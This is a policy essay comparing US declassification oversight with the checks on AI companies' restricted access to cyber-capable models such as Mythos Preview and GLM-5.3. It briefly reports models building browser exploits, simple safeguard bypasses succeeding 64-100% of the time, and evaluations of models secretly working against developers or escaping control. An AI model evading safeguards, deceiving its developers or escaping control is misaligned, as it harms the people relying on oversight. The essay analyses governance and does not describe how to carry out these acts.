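In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". By August four public closed models had done it too, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed it once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

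The same assessment tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On average, the best models exploited 20 of the flaws well enough to run arbitrary code, which would let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 did this for none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers could not have got the same results just by asking.

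AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. With safeguards off, both of these newer OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The capability that Anthropic withheld in April is now in products that anyone can buy, though safeguards keep most customers from using it.

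GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, has much weaker protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In simulated tests, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its own caution was wise and a competitor's release was not. Barry's index also puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about January or February, before Mythos Preview.

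However, GLM-5.3 can do some of the work that made Mythos Preview famous. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 published Firefox fixes. Anthropic's public models, with their safeguards off, built fewer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 a similar task with about $1,000 worth of computing. It produced attacks on six recent Firefox releases that let a malicious website read a visitor's files and steal saved passwords. The two experiments used different flaws and counted success differently, so they don't establish that the models are equally capable, but an attacker could already use GLM-5.3 to build attacks like these.

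### How state secrets should end

On paper, most American state secrets have an expiry date. A 2009 executive order forbids indefinite classification and requires an official who classifies information to name a date or event on which the secrecy will end. If the official cannot, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough.

Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt information in nine categories, including intelligence sources, code-breaking, weapons technology and current war plans. At 50 years, the standard exemptions cover only human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction, though agencies can seek others in extraordinary cases. Agencies need special permission from the government's appeals panel to keep anything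 secret beyond 75 years.

Restricted Data has no such timetable. Since 1998 Congress has also required agencies to check old records for nuclear information before releasing them, unless the records are highly unlikely to contain any. Agencies therefore often have to read a great deal to meet a deadline that was meant to work without review.

Anyone can ask for a particular document sooner through mandatory declassification review. The agency should decide within a year, and the requester can then appeal, eventually to the panel that had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. The panel has released at least part of most documents it has ruled on, which suggests that agencies often withhold too much. Those documents are not a fair sample, though, because people appeal when they think they have a good case.

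Nobody has measured overclassification across the government, but some officials have guessed that it is widespread. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. A former senior official on Ronald Reagan's National Security Council estimated that only about a tenth of classified information needed protection.

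Keeping the secrets is also expensive. ISOO, the office that oversees classification, estimated that the system cost about $18 billion in 2017, with less than 1 percent of that spent on declassification. Officials may lose their careers for releasing something harmful, but are rarely criticized for keeping a harmless document secret for another decade.

### How companies lift their restrictions

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and said it would discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Between the first and last releases, OpenAI and outside researchers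 studied misuse and found that people could adapt the model to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95 percent of the time.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Unlike the final stage of GPT-2's release, this did not make the whole capability public. Anthropic kept the weights private, limited hacking and biology requests, and gave Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Since September it has let the public search for flaws, but still reserves exploit development for approved organisations.

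*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, contrasts the "permanent" registration that Anthropic and OpenAI require with Z.ai's temporary limit. Anthropic has already opened some security work to everyone, so "permanent" is too strong. But neither company appears to have published a date for ending its remaining restrictions, or a measurable condition, such as developers having repaired a given share of reported flaws. Their frameworks describe when to add safeguards in much more detail than when to remove them.

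Z.ai did set an end date when it announced on 14 August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues' tests suggest that two weeks was not enough. A fixed date is easy for outsiders to check, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed. A condition for lifting the restriction could track the danger better, as long as the company cannot quietly change the condition or decide alone that it has been met.

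A company can also restrict a model without setting an end date. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, apparently more powerful than Mythos, that it did not intend to release. No equivalent of the 25-year rule covers Model 2 or Anthropic's records about it, so historians may never see them unless Anthropic publishes them or a court demands them.

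### Is a short delay worth it?

States tend to keep restrictions too long, and companies tend to lift them too early. An agency loses little by keeping a secret too long, while a company loses sales every week it withholds a finished model and may let a competitor catch up. Anthropic admitted in June that it had hidden some of Fable 5's limits partly so that it could release the model sooner. This shows that speed influenced how Anthropic designed the safeguards, though it doesn't prove that Fable 5 came out too early.

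Publishing a model's weights or declassifying a document calls for more caution than opening access to a hosted model, because the company can still switch a hosted model off. Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was short for a step it could not reverse.

The best argument for a delay is that defenders can repair software before attackers have a similar tool. Suppose defenders with a restricted model fix 15 percent of the remaining serious flaws each month. After five months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, they would have fixed 56 percent of the original flaws. At 3 percent a month, they would have fixed only 14 percent, and the delay would have mostly postponed the attacks.

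Some defenders used the time well. By 21 April 2026, Mozilla had found and repaired 271 Firefox flaws with Mythos Preview, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But a repair doesn't protect users until they receive the update. Mozilla publishes some repairs in its source code before they reach users, and the attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 exploited that interval. A software company that ships repairs faster therefore gets more protection from the same delay.

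Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, doubted that the delay mattered much. In early October he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious flaws and attacks followed later that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it". Even without those attacks, GLM-5.3's early record would be poor evidence of what would have happened in April, because defenders had barely started repairing software then and had spent almost five months on it by the time attackers got GLM-5.3.

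Restrictions can also push people towards tools that nobody supervises. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative moves risk elsewhere instead of reducing it, and that poorer countries depend most on open models. A water company that could not join Project Glasswing in April could download GLM-5.3 by September and search its own software for flaws. Anyone planning to attack the company could use the same model to search that software, and neither would have to show identification or leave a record with Z.ai.

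## Who checks the decisions today

A gatekeeper that restricts too much or treats someone unfairly may correct the mistake itself. If it doesn't, someone else needs to be able to see the records and change the decision. Several bodies can do at least part of this for US government secrets, although some are themselves part of the executive branch. No outside body has a general power to make an AI company give access to a user it has refused.

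### Inspections of classified documents

ISOO, the National Archives' classification office, can inspect an agency's files and issue rules that bind every agency. It can also order an agency to declassify information that the agency classified in breach of the executive order on classification. The agency can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret until the appeal is decided.

The archivist of the United States appoints ISOO's director with the president's approval, so the office is not independent of the administration it inspects. In February 2025 President Trump dismissed the archivist, Colleen Shogan, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting archivist. For a time, Rubio therefore headed a department that classifies documents and was also responsible for the office that inspects it.

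The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) can examine only a tiny part of the classification system. Its staff inspected five agencies and read 161 classified documents in the year to September 2024, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). They found errors in 34 percent of the documents, most often a missing list of sources, so this figure measures careless paperwork more than needless secrecy.

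The inspectors also reviewed nine classification guides and found faults in eight. At two agencies, officials had the authority to classify information but had not used it for more than ten years. Only one agency removed people from classified systems when they missed required training. The executive order has strict rules on all these points, but agencies can evidently ignore some of them for years before an inspection.

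### How often the appeals panel overturns an agency

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears the final appeal from someone who has asked an agency to declassify a document. Its members represent the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA can vote on cases about its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, and only the president can change its decisions.

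From 1996 to 2015 the panel reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released additional information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success?* (2017). Figures from the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (2019) and ISOO cover three later fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Appeals decided | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Kept secret | Appeals waiting |
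|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 24 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | About 1,200 |

The panel overturned the agency's decision, at least in part, on 77 percent of the documents in 2018, 53 percent in 2019 and 79 percent in 2024. These are high rates for a panel whose members mostly come from departments that keep secrets themselves.

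The backlog has grown since 2010, when 221 appeals were waiting. In 2024 the panel received 34 new appeals, decided 14 and closed another 44 that were ineligible or withdrawn. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 50 years. In one 2024 decision, the panel released documents from 1961 about American involvement in Laos. Judging by its case number, that appeal had probably been waiting for about ten years.

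Few people use the process. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) describes how a small group of researchers dominates the appeals. The panel also hears challenges from people inside the government, but it received only one in 2024. In that case, the panel let the NSA keep the disputed information classified but required the agency to mark more precisely which parts were secret.

### Inspectors general, Congress and the courts

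Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. They can obtain their agency's records, subpoena documents from private companies and recommend changes, but they cannot declassify anything themselves. The defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, but must then tell Congress why.

In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those at the Defense and State departments. In September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful because he had not given Congress the required 30 days' notice and reasons. But the judge did not reinstate the inspectors general, so their successors know that a president can dismiss them illegally without having to take them back.

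Congress has the most power of these bodies. Its committees can subpoena officials and documents, it controls agencies' budgets, and it could replace the classification order with a law. Each chamber also has a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection. But Congress seldom uses these powers to reduce secrecy. In 1997 a bipartisan commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan urged Congress to write the rules for classification into law, and the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the recommendation was largely ignored.

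Congressional leaders appoint four of the nine members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, and the president appoints the other five. The board can recommend that the president release important records but cannot release them itself. A government shutdown prevented it from meeting in October and November 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). It also had to postpone a public meeting about records of the September 11 attacks. The records it wants released include a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies told the president about al-Qaeda in the three years before the attacks. The commission that investigated the attacks also wanted these records made public. The board has asked for stable funding of its own.

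Courts can order an agency to release a document under the Freedom of Information Act. Judges may read the document in private first, and an agency that disobeys the order risks being held in contempt. But someone has to sue, which costs money and can take years. A requester can instead ask the government's freedom-of-information ombudsman, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), for help, but it can only mediate. OGIS handled 6,061 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *OGIS Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report Now Available*.

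### Company boards and Anthropic's trust

An AI company's directors can reverse almost any decisions its managers make, including those about access. But they are also responsible for the company's success, so they are a weak check when an access decision benefits the business.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to reduce this conflict. In 2023, the company said the trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic and would choose their own successors. The trustees elect most of the board, which can replace the chief executive. However, the same design allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

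The trustees can influence the people who control access to Mythos by replacing directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to correct a single refusal. Under Anthropic's published policies, a rejected applicant cannot appeal to the board or the trust, and there is no public example of either body changing an access decision.

OpenAI, by contrast, is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or halt a model's release. OpenAI agreed to preserve this power when it reorganised in 2025, after negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee could block the release of GPT-6 Cyber entirely, but its job is to judge whether a release is safe, not whether OpenAI has treated applicants fairly.

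Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the business affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do this. A hospital that cannot get a security tool cannot sue on those grounds, even if the directors never considered hospitals.

### METR staff inside Anthropic

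In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

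Anthropic itself chose METR. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and builds OpenAI's models into its own security products.

METR published its first results from this access on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and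 it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is evidence that an evaluator inside the company can still contradict it. Readers have much less information than METR had to judge which of them is right.

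Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR was too small, too close to Anthropic and entirely dependent on the company's permission. METR acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

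METR's November review partly addresses the complaint about closeness, but not the one about power. A bank examiner works for the government, has a legal right to the bank's records and can start proceedings that lead to a fine. METR has no such powers over Anthropic. Neither November publication examined how Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos, so METR could find the company's risk assessments excellent without learning whether Anthropic had wrongly turned away many security researchers.

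### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded to Amodei's promise with a similar one on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
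- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI monitor and correct its training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that gives Transluce's staff less access than OpenAI employees have. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides each request for more access and can ask for redactions before publication. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the work and can report which requests OpenAI refused.

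Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot in which Apollo has a team of six and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo has independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

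NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers complained this fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced. He thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

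These assessments cover how models behave and whether OpenAI can control them. None of the four organisations is responsible for reviewing who gets into Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak Red, and none can change OpenAI's decision.

### Testing agreements with two governments

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US government test their major new models before and after release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, now does this work, and the administration chooses CAISI's director. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that Chris Fall would become director.

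CAISI cannot forbid a release or order a company to give a customer access. Its results may still have serious consequences, because another part of the same department can impose export controls, as it did in June, citing analysis it attributed to CAISI. CAISI has published some of its tests, but it is not required to publish an assessment that leads officials to restrict a model.

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department and also relies on agreements with developers. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The institute publishes some of its results, but it cannot require developers to let it see a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked both companies to delay the institute's access.

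The two governments' testers are more independent of the companies than METR is, because they work for the governments and the companies do not choose them. They mostly test a model's abilities and safeguards, so their results can help a company decide how dangerous a tool is, but not whether a small security firm in Nairobi deserves the same access as a large one in New York.

### What existing AI laws require

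California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 counts making a model available to third parties as a release, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted-access program therefore probably triggers the duty to publish. But the law does not specify whom a company should approve, and it does not require the company to give reasons for a refusal, offer an appeal or count rejected applicants. It protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, but favouritism in choosing customers would not normally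 qualify as either.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar rules. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The Act has no rules on who gets access to a restricted model.

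The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public. The Act's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to do this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

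Even these powers help only people who want a model restricted. The Act and the code do not require a company to admit any particular user, explain a refusal or divide access fairly between countries. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission about a breach of the Act, but refusing a customer is not a breach. A developer can also avoid most of these duties for a model by not offering it in Europe at all.

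The AI laws mainly guard against companies releasing too much, while the appeals panel and the freedom-of-information law mostly push agencies to release more. This makes some sense, because companies tend to lift restrictions too early and agencies tend to keep them too long. But as companies withhold more of their best tools, the risk that they too will keep restrictions too long becomes more important, and the AI laws have no remedy for it.

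### The two systems side by side

| | ISOO and the appeals panel | Inspectors general, Congress and courts | Company boards and Anthropic's trust | Embedded evaluators | CAISI and the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | No, the executive branch chooses them | Yes for Congress and judges; weaker for inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss | Partly, since Anthropic's trustees choose their successors | No, the company invites them | Independent of the company, but not of the government |
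| Access to evidence | Agencies' classified files | Subpoenas for Congress and inspectors general; judges can read disputed documents | Company records | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Power to reverse | Yes, unless the president intervenes | Courts can order release and Congress can change the law; inspectors general can only recommend | Yes, but with no route for outsiders | None | None |
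| Public reporting | Yes, with secrets removed | Usually, with secrets removed | No duty to report access decisions | Yes, with redactions | Allowed, but no general duty |
| Sanctions | ISOO reports violations, and agencies punish staff | Budget cuts, contempt and, through prosecutors, criminal charges | Can dismiss managers | None | None of their own |

Some decisions involve both a company and the government, such as approvals for the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company makes with the US government, and the reported pause in cryptography research. Most of these bodies would see only one side's part in such a decision. ISOO can examine classified documents, but if an official phones a company and asks it to wait, there may be no document to examine. METR can read much of what Anthropic's staff write to each other but has no right to see an agency's files.

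An inspector general could question the officials and subpoena documents from the company. Congress is best placed to find out who really made the decision, because a committee could make both sides testify under oath and publish its conclusions. Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on letters and hearings. The five Democratic senators who asked about the testing framework in August belonged to the minority, which normally cannot issue a subpoena on its own.

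## Whether private control should be placed under public oversight

If an outside body could make AI companies admit users they had refused, the people who know the model best would lose the final say, perhaps to officials with political motives. Without such a body, a few companies will keep deciding which hospitals, banks and governments can use the best tools for finding their own weaknesses.

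### The case for leaving access to companies

A company knows its own model better than anyone else does, because its staff test it for months and watch how customers use it. They can also adjust a filter quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, asks for regulation but concedes the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, doubts that officials can tell whether a model gives an adversary anything new, since that requires up-to-date knowledge of models worldwide. Officials may instead ask whether the model has any sensitive ability, and nearly every advanced model has one.

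But a company's knowledge also has gaps. Anthropic knows what Mythos can do, but the NSA probably knows more about who is attacking hospitals, and government testers have compared models from competing companies. Hoefer thinks officials already have much of the machinery they need and mainly lack a published standard that links test results to restrictions.

Companies can also act faster than legislatures. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But officials with existing powers can be quick too. The June export order, for example, gave Anthropic only ninety minutes' notice. Speed is a better argument for letting companies handle routine applications, which Anthropic aims to answer in as little as two days.

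Most businesses may choose their customers. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who acquire something fairly may transfer it to whomever they like, and Anthropic built Mythos with money that investors gave it willingly. The best reply comes from *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), in which the US Supreme Court let Illinois limit the prices of Chicago's grain elevators. Nine firms controlled the elevators, and much of the Midwest's grain passed through them. Chief Justice Morrison Waite reasoned that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control. Justice Stephen Field objected that this could justify regulating almost any business. His objection is a good reason to regulate narrowly, but a model that finds flaws no other tool can find is more like those elevators than an ordinary shop,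 at least until competitors catch up.

When companies compete, an applicant rejected by one can try another. Suppose two companies each wrongly refuse 5 percent of legitimate applicants and wrongly admit 10 percent of malicious ones. If their mistakes are independent, they will both refuse only one legitimate applicant in 400, but a malicious applicant who tries both has a 19 percent chance of being admitted by at least one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that when several parties can each act alone, the least cautious one tends to decide the outcome. The benefit to legitimate applicants is smaller in practice because the companies ask for similar evidence, so a consultant who cannot satisfy Anthropic may well fail at OpenAI for the same reason.

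The most serious argument for private control is that officials could abuse public oversight for political ends. An official who controlled access to security tools could favour a friendly bank or leave a critical newspaper exposed. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, because a federal court has found that the government retaliated against it for its speech. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes the risk seriously but replies that the government can already take a model down first and argue later, as it did with Fable 5. A formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court would therefore be an improvement. This argument is convincing for written orders but less so for private requests, because a new statute would not stop an official from phoning a company.

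### The case for public oversight

The companies choose who can use their models and also profit from them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that AI developers have borrowed far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' continued confidence. They attribute announcements about dangerous models partly to this need for money. They also point out that the companies owe legal duties to shareholders, creditors and their home government.

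Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible behaviour can benefit a company. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies take much more interest in those practices. This "race to the top" may work for conduct that recruits and customers can see, but it is unlikely to help a small security firm that Anthropic has wrongly refused access, since few recruits will hear about the refusal.

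Access decisions also affect people who have no vote in them and no contract with the company. For example, a patient may be harmed when attackers exploit a flaw that the hospital could have found with a restricted model. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision might affect should have a say in it, but acknowledged that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. No company or government could work like that, but it would be practical to require that the people affected can see the rules and have someone who can object on their behalf. Regulators of electricity and water companies often do this for households.

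Unequal protection is a related worry. Woodward and Rogoyski describe "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old systems on small budgets. AI makes attackers more dangerous to these organisations, but they can make little use of it for defence. They benefit from repairs to widely used software, but those repairs don't fix programs that only a few local hospitals use. Public oversight would not fully solve this problem. A regulator could order a company to give a hospital access to its model, but the hospital might have nobody to fix the flaws the model found.

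A defender who relies on one company's model depends on that company's survival. Woodward and Rogoyski think a failing developer would probably find a buyer, but the buyer might charge more or develop the models more slowly. A hospital can reduce this risk by using models from two companies, but if both are American, it still depends on US government decisions.

### Countries that depend on American models

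Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. Other countries can use the best models only while the country that produced them allows it. After the June export order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

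The United States briefly had a public rule about which countries could receive its technology. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration placed the weights of the most powerful closed models under export control and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies got preferential treatment, countries under arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and the rest faced limits on the computing power they could import. Allies in the middle group objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May before most of it took effect. The rule's criteria were open to dispute, but foreign governments could at least read them, unlike those behind the June 2026 order.

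Satellite navigation shows how countries may respond. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis afterwards. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its long alliance with Washington, while China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS. Woodward and Rogoyski expect similar duplication in AI, because no assurance of access is fully credible.

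That prediction is plausible, but AI is much harder to duplicate. A navigation system can serve for decades with new satellites and upgrades, whereas a leading AI model can fall behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski put the growth in the cost of a leading model at two to three and a half times a year. They therefore advise smaller countries to combine several partial measures:

- negotiating guarantees of access
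- running models on computers inside the country
- keeping open-weight models as a backup
- sharing computing power and expertise with neighbours
- training and keeping their own experts
- maintaining basic security

Open models are an uncertain backup, because the best ones are Chinese and Beijing could restrict future releases. Basic security is cheaper and would help immediately, since most successful intrusions still exploit ordinary failures. A ministry that hasn't installed last year's updates would probably gain more from installing them than from access to Mythos.

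Stronger US oversight would not necessarily help these countries. It could shift control from the company to a regulator that is also unaccountable to their voters and has a duty to put American security first. A foreign government therefore needs a promise from the United States as well as one from the company.

### Amodei's proposals and Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei's June essay proposed regulating advanced AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Developers would have to let qualified outsiders test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The testers could be a government agency or private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. To prevent abuse, Amodei wanted to limit this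 power to the four dangers and add safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model under the bill only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

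Critics objected to the bill's high bar for blocking a model and to its rules for evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the bill did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the companies they assessed could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

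The October bill's rules for evaluators are also a retreat from the proposal in Amodei's own essay. In June he wanted the government to authorise private evaluators and inspect them against set standards. According to Hashim, the bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, nevertheless called the draft a translation of the company's earlier ideas.

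Cimino defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the damage thresholds came from existing California law, and that the power to halt a model was so great that courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He also promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so officials should be able to stop a model before any argument over it begins.

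A court can act quickly. Mowshowitz himself notes that judges can already issue temporary orders about urgent workplace dangers without first notifying the employer. The evidence is a bigger problem. Officials would probably depend on an evaluator chosen by the developer, and if that evaluator missed the danger, a judge could rule within hours and still be wrong.

In November Amodei named five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace of progress overall. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These ideas are more ambitious than the October bill, but they concern how companies build and release models and would not determine which hospitals Anthropic admits.

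### The FRONTIER Act

The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities led Trahan to support the draft it was based on. The bill is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a new under secretary of commerce who would license outside verifiers. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary, who could issue an order suspending or restricting the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and the secretary could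 renew a final order only on a new finding.

The developer could contest the order only after it was issued, but would have more protection than Anthropic had in June. The secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and send a copy to Congress. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to a federal court in Washington.

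The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would discourage some improvised orders, but officials could cite another reason, such as preventing espionage, and use export controls again.

The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run the system. Developers would also hire their own verifiers. The Fathom organisation favours a competitive market of verifiers. Verifiers in such a market could lower their standards to win clients, though licensing would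 make this less likely than under Anthropic's draft.

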